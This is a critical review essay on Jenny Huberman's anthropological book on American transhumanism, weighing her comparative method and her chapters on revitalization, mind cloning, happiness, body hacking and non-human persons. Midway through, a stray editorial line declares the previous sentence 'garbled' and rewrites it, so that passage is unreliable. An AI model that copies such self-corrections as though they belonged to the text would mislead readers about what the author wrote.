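# Jenny Huberman's "Transhumanism: From Ancestors to Avatars": argument, method and reception

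## The book's purpose, central claim and evidence

Transhumanism is a movement to overcome human biological limits through science and technology. Its members hope to extend life radically, strengthen the mind and senses, and bring mood under deliberate control. Many expect these changes to produce posthumans, beings whose capacities far exceed those of any present human. The American movement took shape in southern California in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and its best-known backers now come from Silicon Valley.

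Jenny Huberman, a cultural anthropologist at the University of Missouri–Kansas City, studies the American transhumanist movement in *Transhumanism: From Ancestors to Avatars*. Cambridge University Press published the book online in December 2020, with a copyright date of 2021, in a series that aims to be readable for college students and useful to professional anthropologists. Huberman (2020) defines the movement broadly. She includes life extension, space colonization, humanlike robots, copying minds into software, engineering happiness and augmenting bodies, because she sees them as a single attempt to redesign the species and its society. The anthropologist Abou Farman (2022), in the encyclopedia entry *Transhumanism*, defines the movement's core more narrowly, as the belief that the human mind reduces to information. If Farman is right, only Huberman's chapters on immortality and the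 self address that core, but on her own account, plans for the family and the economy deserve equal attention.

### Origin and central claim

Huberman came to transhumanism through another project. She was writing about how loss, mourning and memorialization are changing in the digital age when she came across *Virtually Human* (2014), by the prominent American transhumanist Martine Rothblatt. Rothblatt predicts that people will copy their minds into software, a procedure she calls mind cloning, and so outlive their bodies. In her introduction, Huberman recalls reading a little of the book, putting it down and blurting out that this was "completely crazy". She found the prospect of dinner with a great-great-grandmother's avatar rather horrifying.

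Huberman's teaching gave her another way to read transhumanism. Every semester she introduces students to cultural anthropology through standard topics such as the person, the body, kinship and cosmology, and she noticed that transhumanists want to redesign exactly these things. She could therefore stop asking what was wrong with them and compare their ideas of a person or a family with those that people have held in other times and places.

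Huberman wants to analyse transhumanism as a social and cultural movement and to use it to teach a new generation of students what anthropologists do. Her central claim serves both aims. Anthropologists have spent more than a century recording how different societies understand persons, bodies, relatives, the cosmos and the economy, and transhumanists propose a new version of each. She argues that readers who compare these proposals with the anthropological record can tell which parts are new and which are old human concerns in a new form.

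In her *Conclusion* (pages 218–222), Huberman explains what she expects comparison to achieve. It gives the researcher leads, advice she takes from the sociologist C. Wright Mills, who recommended looking for comparable and extreme cases. It also keeps alternatives in view, so that nobody mistakes the future transhumanists describe for the only one possible. Finally, it reveals similarities, which in this case make a seemingly alien group look more like other people. These expectations are reasonable, but a comparison depends heavily on which cases are chosen, and Huberman chooses hers from a particular range.

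| Chapter and pages | Transhumanist project | Earlier work set beside it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Is Transhumanism a Revitalization Movement? (21–46) | The movement as a whole | Anthony Wallace's model of revitalization movements (1956) |
| 2. Ancestors and Avatars (47–67) | Immortality through mind cloning | Studies of ancestor-making, notably Meyer Fortes on the Tallensi of Ghana; Robert Jay Lifton and Eric Olson on symbolic immortality (1974) |
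| 3. Happily Ever After (68–95) | The abolition of suffering | Ruth Benedict, *Patterns of Culture* (1934) |
| 4. The Social Skin, the Antisocial Skin, and the Pursuit of Morphological Freedom (96–126) | The right to modify one's body | Terence Turner on the Kayapo of Brazil (1980); Daniel Rosenblatt on "modern primitives" in the United States (1997) |
| 5. Decoding the Self (127–154) | The self as a pattern of information, in a world shared with powerful machines | A. Irving Hallowell on the Ojibwa of the Lake Winnipeg region (1955, 1960) |
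| 6. Rethinking Kinship Systems (155–181) | Digital offspring, robot companions and new forms of reproduction | David Schneider, *American Kinship* (1968) |
| 7. From Original Affluence to Posthuman Abundance (182–216) | An economy without scarcity | Marshall Sahlins, "The Original Affluent Society" (1968) |

The works in the right-hand column differ widely in kind. Wallace offers a general model of how movements develop, which Huberman applies phase by phase in *Is Transhumanism a Revitalization Movement?*. Benedict, Turner and Hallowell describe particular peoples. Rosenblatt and Schneider write about Americans, so the comparisons in two of the chapters are partly or wholly within one country, and they show change over a few decades more than differences between cultures.

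### The "back to the future" approach

Huberman's name for all this is a "back to the future" approach: she studies a futurist movement with the older theories of anthropology. She admits that the choice is deeply unfashionable. An anthropologist of her generation with an interest in machines might more readily have turned to cyborg anthropology, which examines people and their technologies together, or to posthumanist anthropology, which gives animals, microbes and objects a part in social life. (The shared word can mislead. Posthumanist anthropologists want to study more than humans; transhumanists want to become more than human.)

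Huberman does not object to these schools and says she looks forward to work on transhumanism that uses them. She takes a different approach partly because she became an anthropologist out of an interest in people. As a teacher, she also shares the anthropologist Richard Wilk's complaint, made in 2018, that students no longer recognize the names of the discipline's great figures. Her intellectual reason is that people who know the past are less easily misled about what is new. Her best example is anthropology's own "ontological turn", whose proponents urged their colleagues at the turn of this century to take seriously other peoples' ideas of what exists. Huberman finds its central premises in essays that Hallowell published in 1955 and 1960.

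That is a good argument for reading Hallowell but a weaker one for leaving the newer theories aside, because a scholar could compare transhumanists with the Ojibwa and also ask what part the machines themselves play. Huberman more or less grants this when she says that both orientations have merits and limitations.

### Understanding before criticism

Huberman saw much of the existing scholarship as an effort to prove transhumanists wrong. She cites the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, who called transhumanism the most dangerous idea in the world, and the philosopher Gary Elkins, who argued that transhumanists misunderstand human nature because they reduce the essence of a person to information. She answers both with cultural relativism, the anthropologist's rule of understanding beliefs in their own setting before judging them. On page 11, she remarks that anthropologists would find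 it odd if a colleague set out to show that the Nuer of East Africa have a defective idea of human nature. She wants scholars to ask what leads transhumanists to think a person is information, instead of asking, like Elkins, whether that is true.

Huberman's rule is that scholars should understand transhumanism before they judge it, not that they should never judge it. She justifies the rule with the many cases in which outsiders intervened in other people's lives before they understood them, and she later makes criticisms of her own, especially about the pressure that a right to enhancement could put on those who decline it. Still, the analogy with the Nuer is weak in two respects. First, Elkins makes a philosophical claim that is either true or false, and even a good explanation of why some Americans find the opposite view attractive does not settle which. Second, transhumanists, unlike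 the Nuer, have plans for the whole species and wealthy and powerful allies, so outsiders have a stake in judging those plans that they never had in judging Nuer cosmology. Huberman recognizes this second difference. She suspects that the movement's power is what makes scholars so anxious, and she answers that it gives critics who want to be effective even more reason to understand the movement first.

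Much of what transhumanists propose does not exist. Huberman studies the technological imagination behind it, meaning the way people picture the future through technology, and does not try to decide whether the proposals will ever be realised. She takes the concept chiefly from Anne Balsamo's 2011 work. Balsamo sees influence in both directions, since existing technology gives people material for imagining, and people carry the assumptions of their present culture into whatever they imagine. A forecast can therefore be evidence about the forecaster's society even if it never comes true. Rothblatt, for instance, applies the politics of twentieth-century America to a new kind of citizen when she expects the digital offspring of mind clones to stage civil rights movements and win the status of flesh-and-blood humans.

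Huberman also adopts Balsamo's claim that imagination helps shape what people build, which is harder to establish from texts alone. In her conclusion, she cites the investors who fund research on radical life extension and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, who names science fiction characters as his mentors. Diamandis's recollection of what inspired him is weak support for a causal claim. The investments are better evidence, but they fit equally well with investors simply expecting a profit, a motive to which Huberman herself gives considerable weight.

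### Sources, interviews and the missing fieldwork

Most of Huberman's evidence comes from what transhumanists have published: books, manifestos, interviews, recorded talks, websites, blogs and discussion forums. She and Michelle Smirnova, a colleague at Kansas City, also won a grant that paid for them to attend the BDYHAX conventions in Austin, Texas, in 2018 and 2019 and to interview more than forty people. She gives these details in her acknowledgements, which the publisher of the Polish translation, *Transhumanizm* (2023), also prints. Some of the people she met at conventions and other gatherings later gave her long interviews by Skype.

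The interviewees were associated with one wing of the movement, the DIY transhumanists. These body hackers, biohackers and "grinders" experiment on themselves with cheap, openly shared technology, such as magnets and chips under the skin. Huberman relied largely on print and video for the wealthy and famous wing. She does not say in her note on methods how she and Smirnova chose the forty interviewees or what they asked them, so readers cannot judge how far the answers represent even the body hackers.

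She did not do what anthropologists usually do, which is to live among the people they describe for a long period. On pages 17 to 20 she gives five reasons, two of which she numbers "third":

- Transhumanists have no common home. They meet at conferences and conventions, or through companies, think tanks and journals, and an anthropologist has no one place in which to settle.
- The elite among them are hard to reach.
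- The American movement developed largely online, where its members write and talk so copiously that Huberman found them easy to listen to even when she could not observe their daily lives.
- She wanted an overview of everything transhumanists propose, and long immersion would have yielded a richer account of particular initiatives instead.
- Nobody can say exactly who is a transhumanist. Some scientists do work that the movement celebrates without belonging to it, and some of its loudest advocates do no research. Huberman's remedy was to concentrate on people who claim the name.

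These reasons are not equally strong. Huberman lists anthropologists who have done long fieldwork among seekers of immortality, Mormon transhumanists and space entrepreneurs, so the scattering of the movement and the status of its leaders do not rule fieldwork out. Its life online does not either, since Tom Boellstorff, whose work she cites, did his fieldwork inside the virtual world Second Life. Deciding who counts as a transhumanist is as much a problem for a reader of texts as for a fieldworker, and she does not apply her remedy strictly. *From Original Affluence to Posthuman Abundance* discusses Eric Drexler, the pioneer of nanotechnology, at length because transhumanists embraced him as a visionary. The remaining reason, her wish for breadth, seems to me the one that justifies her decision, and it is a sound one for an introductory book.

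The last sentence above was garbled. It should read "That leaves the wish for breadth, which is a sound reason for an introductory book and probably the deciding one."

Anthropologists have expected one another to do fieldwork since Bronislaw Malinowski's work of the 1920s, and they have long criticized colleagues who work from the library. Huberman concedes that her approach may put her closer to James Frazer and E. B. Tylor, who compared the world's customs from their armchairs in the late nineteenth century, than to Malinowski. She also acknowledges that some will see this as a "problem", a word she takes from a 2019 text by Farman that she quotes in her *Notes* (page 238). Farman, writing before her book appeared, observed that until recently few scholars or journalists who wrote about transhumanism had spent much time with transhumanist groups. He had done so himself, and the essay *Can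 Anthropology Look to the Future?*, in Public Books, counts him among the first anthropologists to take the movement seriously.

Huberman replies that a mode of inquiry defines anthropology, and that any work that contributes to the comparative study of humankind qualifies. If fieldwork were the test, she argues, a growing number of sociologists, political scientists and even journalists ought to call themselves anthropologists. This shows that fieldwork is not enough to make someone an anthropologist, but she needs to show that an anthropologist can do without it. Comparison is also not much more exclusive to anthropology than fieldwork, since she takes her own advice on comparison from a sociologist.

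Huberman could have defended her method better by citing the anthropology her own chapters draw on. Sahlins wrote "The Original Affluent Society" by rereading what others had reported about hunter-gatherers. Schneider, as Huberman explains in *Rethinking Kinship Systems*, set out to describe the symbols of American kinship rather than how families actually live. If those works are classics of anthropology, a study of published visions can be anthropology too.

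Farman's remark, however, is about what scholars can know, which a definition of the discipline does not address. Books and talks are good evidence of what transhumanists imagine, perhaps the best there is, since no families of mind clones exist to study, but they are poor evidence of how people live with such ideas or what they say without an audience. Huberman wants to know what calling oneself a transhumanist does for a person, and that is partly a question about conduct. The comparisons can also become lopsided. *Ancestors and Avatars* compares rites that people perform, with all their failures and obligations, to a technology known only from its advocates' predictions. Huberman accepts the general point and writes that fieldworkers will produce insights that her book cannot.

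Huberman also confines herself mainly to the United States and warns that American transhumanists do not speak for those elsewhere. In Russia, for example, futurists hold a much wider range of political views. She describes the most influential American figures as highly educated, mostly white men with libertarian outlooks. In her notes she cites an estimate of between 10,000 and 25,000 transhumanists worldwide. Much of the testimony comes from a few prolific authors, including Rothblatt, Drexler, Diamandis and the philosopher David Pearce. Huberman also analyses the writings of James Hughes, who argues for a more egalitarian transhumanism and who answered her questions about the American movement and gave her feedback.

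## The movement, immortality and happiness

### Is transhumanism a revitalization movement?

Huberman begins with the American transhumanist movement as a whole, applying a theory that Anthony Wallace developed for very different cases, including the Ghost Dance, early Buddhist cults and the French Revolution. *Revitalization Movements* (Wallace 1956) defines such a movement as a deliberate, organized effort by members of a society to build a more satisfying culture. Wallace used the term "mazeway" for the picture of self, society and world that a person relies on to cope with life. A society stays in a steady state while its members share a mazeway that works, but conquest, disaster or economic change can make that mazeway useless. Individuals then come under stress, some cling to old habits while others try new ones, and eventually the parts of the culture no longer fit together. Wallace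 called this condition cultural distortion and expected revitalization movements to grow out of it.

In such a movement, a visionary proposes a new way of living (mazeway reformulation), preaches it (communication) and gathers converts and disciples (organization). The leaders meet resistance and modify their message (adaptation). If most people come to accept the message, the society changes (cultural transformation), and the new ways settle into ordinary institutions (routinization). Huberman treats these as six successive phases. Wallace called them functions and placed them all in one stage of a longer process whose stages overlap, so his scheme could probably accommodate a movement that performed them out of order.

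Huberman traces the stress to the Cold War, although southern California during the technology boom of the late 1980s is not an obvious place to look for it. Fear of communism and nuclear annihilation lasted well into the Reagan years, and she sees two opposite responses to it. Evangelical Christians gave up on progress and looked to the return of Christ, while transhumanists trusted in more science and technology, and in free enterprise. She argues that each side hardened in reaction to the other, but adds in a note that both were anti-communist, favoured free markets and offered salvation to individuals more than to society.

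The rivalry is real, but Huberman's evidence for it mostly dates from after the movement had formed. The evangelical author Stephen Quayle denounced transhumanists in 2003, and Zoltan Istvan, the Transhumanist Party's presidential candidate in 2016, predicted a national conflict with Christians in 2018. She quotes no transhumanist from the movement's formative years on nuclear war or evangelicals. Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, gives a more mundane account of the movement's origin. Enthusiasts for space colonies, life extension and cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) formed many small, often isolated groups in the 1970s and 1980s, and an online mailing list helped bring them together in the 1990s. The early internet explains that timing at least as well as fear of nuclear war, which was receding by then.

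The mailing list belonged to the Extropy Institute. Max More, a philosopher who had emigrated from Britain, and Tom Morrow, a Silicon Valley attorney, founded the institute in 1992. They coined "extropy" as the opposite of entropy and promised perpetual progress and boundless expansion. Huberman takes their principles as the new mazeway. She also notes that both men changed their surnames, More from O'Connor and Morrow from Bell, which comes fairly close to the personal transformation Wallace expected of a prophet.

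Otherwise this phase fits transhumanism only loosely. With few exceptions, the religious movements Wallace knew of began in one person's visions. Transhumanism had several visionaries, including the futurist FM-2030, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and they took much of their inspiration from science fiction. Most also came from privileged backgrounds, so they were not deprived. Huberman answers with the anthropologist David Aberle's idea of relative deprivation, the gap between what people feel entitled to expect and what they get. On this account, men who expected technology to defeat death could feel deprived by an ordinary human life.

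Communication and organization fit transhumanism better. The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey calls himself a crusader, and transhumanists publish many manifestos. The World Transhumanist Association, founded in 1998, gave them a common declaration of principles and an annual conference. After its members elected the sociologist James Hughes secretary, the association adopted a constitution and built a network of local groups. By 2005, according to Bostrom, it had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries.

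Huberman is inconsistent about who founded this Association. In her introduction, *Thinking through Transhumanism* (2020), she names More as one of the founders (page 3). On page 31 she says the Extropy Institute developed into the Association, and on page 35 she credits the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce. Bostrom's history supports the account on page 35. He and Pearce founded the Association in early 1998, and the Extropy Institute still had its own president in 2005.

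The slip affects her argument about adaptation. In her account, transhumanists changed their message in the 2000s, when the terrorist attacks of September 11, the financial crisis of 2008 and other worries had darkened the national mood. They made four changes:

- They tempered their optimism. Bostrom published an influential essay on the ways humanity might become extinct, and in the 2009 version of the Transhumanist Declaration they conceded that "not all change is progress" and made reducing such risks an urgent priority.
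- They cultivated academic respectability, notably through the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which Bostrom and Hughes founded in 2004.
- They grew friendlier to religion. Hughes, a former Buddhist monk, wrote about what religious and transhumanist ideas have in common.
- They broadened their politics. In *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), Hughes set out a "democratic transhumanism" in which government regulates new technologies and makes them available to everyone.

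The Institute did not turn into the Association, so the differences between them don't show one group learning from resistance. In *Announcement*, the message that made the Association public, Bostrom (1998) already gave its aim as making transhumanism a mainstream academic discipline, and promised to publicize the risks of technology as well as the benefits. The first two changes were therefore part of the Association's purpose from the start, before the shocks that Huberman links them to. A better example of adaptation is More, who later replaced "spontaneous order", a libertarian principle, with "open society" in his list.

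Huberman says the movement has not reached the last two phases. Cultural transformation requires a majority, and transhumanists are few, although their ideas have spread far beyond the movement's members. Routinization is even further off, because many religious and secular Americans reject the whole programme.

It is hard to see what evidence could have counted against Wallace's model. Huberman finds stress beneath southern California's apparent prosperity, and she measures the seemingly privileged founders' deprivation against their own hopes, a standard by which anyone who wants change is deprived. The movement has not completed all the model's phases, but Wallace allowed that many movements stall. Glazier, in the *Encyclopedia of Religion and Society*, attributes to Wallace the claim that a prophet emerges whenever there is individual or social stress, but every large society has some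 stress and someone with a plan. A test would need a measure of stress that did not depend on the movement's existence, or letters from the founders showing what troubled them at the time.

Huberman might reply that she uses the model to find things rather than prove them, and she does conclude that it may be too early to answer her own question. The model works for that purpose, since it led her to compare the movement's history with that of the evangelicals. But this does not justify the stronger claim in her introduction that she shows that transhumanism emerged as a response to societal stress.

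She also uses Wallace to reframe the dispute over whether transhumanism is a religion. Two religious studies scholars see religious elements in it. Robert Geraci calls it a new religious movement whose visions of the future borrow from Jewish and Christian ideas of the apocalypse, and Hava Tirosh-Samuelson calls it a secularist faith that mixes religious and secular motifs. Farman regards it as a secular attempt to use science to find purpose in a universe that science had emptied of purpose, and he stresses how much it matters to transhumanists not to be religious. Huberman proposes asking instead whether transhumanism is a revitalization movement, a category that includes both religious and secular movements, in order to focus on how it changes culture.

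This is useful, but it doesn't settle the dispute. In a note, Huberman quotes Wallace's own criterion, that religious action deals with supernatural beings and secular action with human relationships. By that criterion, most American transhumanists are secular, and Farman is closer to the truth. But Wallace also thought that all organized religions could be relics of old revitalization movements, so Geraci could accept Huberman's new question and answer that transhumanism is a religion in its early years.

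### Ancestors and avatars

Huberman's comparison of ancestors with avatars is the fullest example of her method. She starts with the psychologists Robert Jay Lifton and Eric Olson, who argued in 1974 that people everywhere fear death and seek symbolic immortality through children, lasting works, religion, nature or ecstatic experience. Transhumanists insist that their immortality will be actual. Huberman sets that claim aside at first and asks what each route to immortality requires of people.

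According to the anthropologist Meyer Fortes, a man among the Tallensi of northern Ghana becomes an ancestor only if he has living descendants of the right kind, above all a son. His authority survives more than his personality does, and it continues to regulate relations among the people he leaves behind. A son cannot sacrifice to his paternal ancestors until his own father is dead, so ritual also maintains the order of the generations.

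Rothblatt's mind clone has two parts. The mindfile is a digital record of a person's thoughts, memories, feelings and attitudes. The mindware is an operating system that processes the record and works out how that person would respond to something new. When the body dies, Rothblatt expects the clone to miss the body as an amputee misses a limb, but not to feel that it has died. The clone could then live on in an avatar, which may be a virtual, robotic or grown body.

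Huberman treats Rothblatt's mindfile proposal as the same project as whole brain emulation, but the two differ in method. Bostrom explains that engineers would emulate a brain by scanning it in fine detail, reconstructing its network of neurons and running the result on a powerful computer. Rothblatt would instead infer the mind from a mindfile, the records a person leaves. A sceptic could accept that a scanned brain preserves a person but regard a mindfile as only a detailed record of one.

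The main contrasts that Huberman draws are these:

| | Making an ancestor | Making an avatar |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Kinship and a place in the lineage | Individual choice, which some call a right |
| Means | Rituals that surviving kin owe to the dead | Technology that people arrange for themselves |
| The past | A resource for securing the future | A burden to leave behind |
| Death | The dead must depart before they can help the living | Death is a technical problem, and nobody need leave |
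| Setting | Burial grounds, shrines and ancestral land | Cyberspace or outer space |

The most revealing contrast concerns death. The Sora of eastern India speak with their dead through a shaman until the ancestor dies again in the underworld and becomes a butterfly that nobody can contact. Such customs let the bereaved continue a relationship and eventually end it. Rothblatt, by contrast, looks forward to sharing holidays and family news indefinitely. Huberman reasonably suspects that this would change how people grieve, though nobody yet knows how.

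Huberman's contrast between kinship and choice is weaker. Rothblatt says she hopes to stay connected to her family and its later generations, which is clearly a kinship motive. Huberman also reports in a note that Nikolai Fedorov, who inspired much of Russian transhumanism, wanted to use technology to resurrect the dead, which he considered a duty that children owe their ancestors. The individualism therefore seems to come from America rather than from the technology.

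Huberman writes that transhumanists doubt that others can be relied on to keep them alive, but an avatar would still depend on people to maintain its computers. Bostrom recounts that two early cryonics organizations went bankrupt and let their frozen patients thaw. Those patients had depended on a company staying solvent, much as a Tallensi father depends on his son. The past is also a resource for transhumanists, as well as a burden. A mindfile consists entirely of a person's past, and the neuroscientist Randal Koene traces his interest in copying minds to a novel that Arthur C. Clarke published in 1956. Huberman compares such fiction to the myths that give ancestors their authority.

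Huberman concludes on page 67 that treating the essence of a person as a pattern of information is as much a symbolic act as treating it as a soul or an ancestor. No scan could show that the pattern is the person. Somebody has to decide that memory and character matter and that the body or a position in a lineage does not. She is persuasive on this point. Some transhumanists would agree that the question is open, since Bostrom reports that they disagree about whether the original person would survive uploading.

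The claim that a copy is the same person may be symbolic, but the claim that engineers can build software that remembers and reasons as that person did is factual, and believers in the soul make no comparable prediction. Huberman also goes further than her method permits. She promised to understand transhumanists without trying to prove them wrong, but when she says that people are once again using symbols to overcome "otherwise intractable problems", she implies that Rothblatt's actual immortality will turn out to be symbolic.

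### Suffering and the good life

Huberman turns next to what transhumanists think would make an endless life worth living. She follows Ruth Benedict, who argued in *Patterns of Culture* (1934) that each culture selects a few values from a wide range of human possibilities. Benedict described the Plains Indians as "Dionysian" people who prized personal initiative and sought visions beyond ordinary experience, sometimes through bodily pain, and the Zuñi as "Apollonian" people who valued moderation, cooperation and sobriety, even in grief.

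Alongside them, Huberman discusses David Pearce's online manifesto *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995). Pearce, a British utilitarian who judges actions by the happiness they produce, argues that biotechnology should abolish suffering in all sentient life. In his view, pain and anxiety evolved because they helped our ancestors' genes spread, not because they are good for anyone. He thinks political reform and personal success cannot relieve them for long, because each person's mood returns to a level set by biology. He proposes resetting that level with drugs and genetic engineering.

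Pearce proposes "gradients of bliss", in which moods would vary between good and marvellous, rather than equal and constant bliss for everyone. People still need signals that something is wrong, and he grants that discontent may have driven progress. A drop from marvellous to good would provide the warning that pain provides now, without the misery. The proposal also answers Freud's view, which Huberman brings in, that frustrated instincts had helped to build civilization by being redirected into art and science.

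Huberman finds Pearce's vision mostly Dionysian, since he wants ecstasy, individual freedom and expansion through the cosmos, whereas the Zuñi wanted moderation. Yet Pearce also values industriousness, promising stronger willpower and complaining that ordinary routes to happiness are inefficient. He would make people more sociable by using chemicals to increase their capacity for empathy, while Huberman notes that other societies build solidarity through gifts, kinship and ritual.

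Huberman challenges Pearce's view that suffering has only a biological function by citing cases in which people value it. Young male healers in an Apostolic church in Botswana take on their patients' pain and gain renown for it. Pashtun women establish their honour by enduring hardship gracefully. People on the Micronesian island of Yap are suspicious of happiness because it draws attention away from others, and they think that suffering directs a family towards its future. Huberman argues that abolishing suffering would impoverish social, moral and religious life.

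These cases show that suffering can be meaningful, but not that people would be worse off without it. Pearce's reply is that people have always struggled to find some value in anguish they could not escape. Huberman quotes this but does not treat it as a reply. The Botswana healers even support Pearce's view, since they take on pain to make it more bearable for someone else. The case from Yap is harder for him to answer, because people there have doubts about happiness itself.

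Huberman's cross-cultural comparisons work better against Pearce's biological claims. Pearce cites the incest taboo as a universal that natural selection explains. Huberman replies that its content varies enormously. Among the Na of prerevolutionary China, a woman could acceptably bear her biological father's child but could not even discuss sex with the men of her mother's line. The example does not refute Pearce, who claims only that genes bias our values, but it shows that such a bias leaves much unexplained.

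Huberman has some grounds for treating Pearce as representative of transhumanists in general. Pearce co-founded the Association, its Declaration includes a commitment to the well-being of all sentience, and Bostrom included his programme in an early overview, *What Is Transhumanism?*. But Bostrom's later history describes it as Pearce's "own distinctive flavor of transhumanism". The passage Huberman quotes from the 2009 Declaration calls for alleviating grave suffering, a goal that most doctors would endorse and that falls far short of abolishing suffering. She concedes in a note that not all transhumanists share Pearce's view of biology, and that Rothblatt rejects such determinism in writing about sex and gender. The chapter is a good account of one influential thinker, but many of the beliefs it attributes to transhumanists should be attributed to Pearce.

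Critics complained that Benedict described differences between peoples without explaining them, and later researchers pointed to material conditions, arguing that Plains hunters and warriors needed daring and Pueblo farmers needed cooperation. Huberman similarly explains Pearce's ideas through flexible accumulation, the geographer David Harvey's term for the recent form of capitalism that emphasizes speed, innovation and customization. Pearce wants efficiency, productivity, endless choice and moods people can adjust to taste, and he prefers individual remedies to social ones, a correspondence Huberman calls striking (p. 93).

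Pearce's ideas about happiness do resemble the values of flexible accumulation, but the resemblance does not explain why he holds them. Huberman herself traces his wish to maximize happiness to utilitarians such as Jeremy Bentham, who wrote long before flexible accumulation existed. Evangelicals live under the same capitalism but reject the transhumanist future. Some of Pearce's ideas also fit the explanation badly. He wants to end the suffering of animals, which are not consumers, and he thinks that even the greatest successes "turn to ashes", a view at odds with the restless ambition that such an economy encourages.

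Capitalism may better explain which transhumanist ideas prosper than why anyone first held them. Huberman's chapter on immortality provides evidence for this. The investor Peter Thiel has paid for de Grey's research on ageing, and the Russian billionaire Dmitry Itskov helped Koene start his organization for copying minds. Huberman names no such patron for Pearce, who publishes on his own website.

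## The body, the self, the family and the economy

### The sovereign skin

Pearce's plan to redesign moods is one use of what transhumanists call morphological freedom, the right they claim to modify one's body as one wishes or to refuse modification. This right has been in the Transhumanist Declaration since 1998. The transhumanist Anders Sandberg describes it as a negative right, meaning that nobody may force people to change or stop them from changing, but nobody has to help them either. In *The Social Skin, the Antisocial Skin, and the Pursuit of Morphological Freedom*, Huberman asks whether anyone's body could be that independent of society.

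Huberman found grounds for doubt in Terence Turner's 1980 account of the surface of the body as a frontier between the individual and society, and of adornment as the language in which people show where they belong. The Kayapo of Brazil, for example, treat hair as an extension of a person's biological energy into social space. Under their rules, nursing infants, mothers and initiated men wear it long, while weaned children and adolescents wear it short. Parents who lose a child cut their hair, because they share a bodily substance with the child and the death has diminished them. Older men wear a lip plug as a sign of their power as speakers.

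In 1997 Turner's student Daniel Rosenblatt wrote about American "Modern Primitives," who took up tattooing, piercing and scarification to reject a society they found alienating and to express a more authentic self. Rosenblatt argued that their rebellion was a product of Western culture, in which writers since Rousseau have used "primitive" people to criticize civilization. He also found it ironic that the peoples these Americans imitated mostly adorned themselves to fit in.

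Huberman uses the term "sovereign skin" for the transhumanist ideal of a body that only its owner controls, and she examines it mainly through DIY transhumanists. Some of their implants are useful. A man at the BDYHAX convention told her the chip in his hand would save him from worrying about his car keys. Rich Lee, a well-known grinder, has magnets in his fingertips that let him feel electromagnetic fields. Other men have put lights under their skin to make their tattoos glow. Tim Cannon implanted a device in his arm that sends readings from his body to the internet, but a transhumanist magazine described the operation as more of an artistic demonstration than a practical one. Huberman concludes that usefulness is often an alibi, a term she borrows from the sociologist Jean Baudrillard.

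Almost all the male grinders and body hackers Huberman interviewed said they had implants, or admired other people's, "because it's cool". Gabriel, from Florida, could not choose one person who inspired him, because he found anybody who was creating something "particularly awesome". Another man, surrounded by admirers in the hotel lobby, contrasted his friends, who got things done, with hippies playing bongos. Huberman interprets "cool" as praise for making and doing, and as part of a "technomasculinity" that men display through technical daring (pp. 109–110). She thinks an implant brings a man prestige much as a lip plug does among the Kayapo.

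These interviews are good evidence that body hackers care what other body hackers think, and so make decisions about their bodies less independently than they claim. They are weaker evidence about masculinity, because Huberman does not report how women at the conventions explained their implants. If women also said "cool", the word would be better evidence about the subculture than about manhood. The lip plug is also a loose comparison, since it marks a man's seniority, whereas any newcomer can get a magnet.

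Huberman's interpretation of artificial wombs goes further beyond the evidence. Turner wrote that Kayapo women reproduce individuals and families while men reproduce society as a whole. Pearce hopes that artificial wombs will free human development from the constraints of the birth canal, and Huberman infers that men will use the technology to take over reproduction. She admits on page 114 that the analogy is imperfect. She quotes nothing in which Pearce gives this role to men. She also quotes Rothblatt on growing bodies outside the womb, but Rothblatt is a transgender woman who objects to dividing people into two sexes.

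Huberman's best argument is about what happens to people who decline enhancement. The convention's welcome bag contained a sample of Qualia, a dietary supplement whose makers urged buyers to "become remarkable" and presented improving one's own brain as a way of serving the greater good. Farman noticed a similar shift among Americans seeking immortality, who hoped for a better life from molecules instead of social reform. The keynote speaker, Justin Sanchez of the US military research agency DARPA, showed a wounded soldier regaining a sense of touch through a prosthesis, and suggested that such repairs were a first step towards enhancing everyone. But the organizers also screened a documentary in which people with disabilities discuss the dangers of enhancement.

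Huberman predicts that such promotion will create "technonormativity", new standards that people will have to use technology to meet. She argues on page 125 that transhumanists overlook this because they expect that having a right will keep individuals steadfast, whatever society thinks. For instance, a student has the right to decline a drug that most classmates take, but may then lose a scholarship to one of them.

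Sandberg is less naive than this criticism implies. In a passage Huberman quotes, he calls for ethical safeguards in culture and institutions, and the right to morphological freedom is only one of them. But he worries about compulsion, and the student's classmates have not compelled anyone. Huberman has found a real gap in his argument. However, her evidence, mostly advertising and speeches, shows people promoting a new standard but does not show anyone already suffering under it.

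### Persons who are not human

A. Irving Hallowell, who studied the Ojibwa in the 1930s, argued that people live in a "behavioral environment" shaped by their culture, so an outsider cannot explain their conduct from their physical surroundings alone. The Ojibwa environment included what he called "other-than-human" persons, among them bears, thunder and the sun. The Ojibwa expected the sun to rise as one expects a neighbour to keep to a routine, not because a law of nature made it rise, and they knew that it might not.

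These persons differed in power. The *pawáganak*, whom the Ojibwa usually met in dreams, were stronger than any human and could help or harm. People sought their blessings through respect and reciprocity. People were also wary of one another, because anyone might wish them ill, and Hallowell thought even their generosity was often self-protection.

In *Decoding the Self*, Huberman finds several of these ideas among transhumanists. The Ojibwa locate a person's essence in the soul and transhumanists in the mind, but both believe it can leave the body. Both still protect the body, as when the Ojibwa kept their hair and nail clippings away from sorcerers and Kurzweil took 250 supplements a day. Some transhumanists also expect experiences in virtual worlds to matter as much as dreams did to the Ojibwa.

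Transhumanists expect to live among artificial persons, and some have started to prepare the law for them. In a 2003 mock trial, Rothblatt argued a motion to stop a company from disconnecting a conscious computer. Istvan helped draft a bill of rights that covers sentient artificial intelligences. Hughes would make self-awareness and desire the threshold for citizenship, rather than membership of the human species.

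The Ojibwa ranked persons by power, and Huberman argues that transhumanists rank them by intelligence. She notes that transhumanist authors quote many great thinkers in their books, and she takes this as a claim to belong among them. Kurzweil calls intelligence the most powerful force in the universe. He also thinks machines will surpass people so quickly that people will have to merge with them just to get by.

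If machines become more powerful than people, their intentions will matter a great deal. Bostrom compares future humans to gorillas, whose fate depends more on us than on them. The artificial intelligence researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote a 278-page report on designing a "Friendly" AI. Francis Heylighen, a director of the Global Brain Institute, expects a benevolent network of people and machines to solve all our problems. The entrepreneur Elon Musk, by contrast, has said that AI is likely to destroy humanity. Kurzweil considers whether we live in a simulation whose operators could switch it off, and he advises us to be interesting so that they keep it running. Huberman compares this advice with Ojibwa efforts to win the favour of powerful beings.

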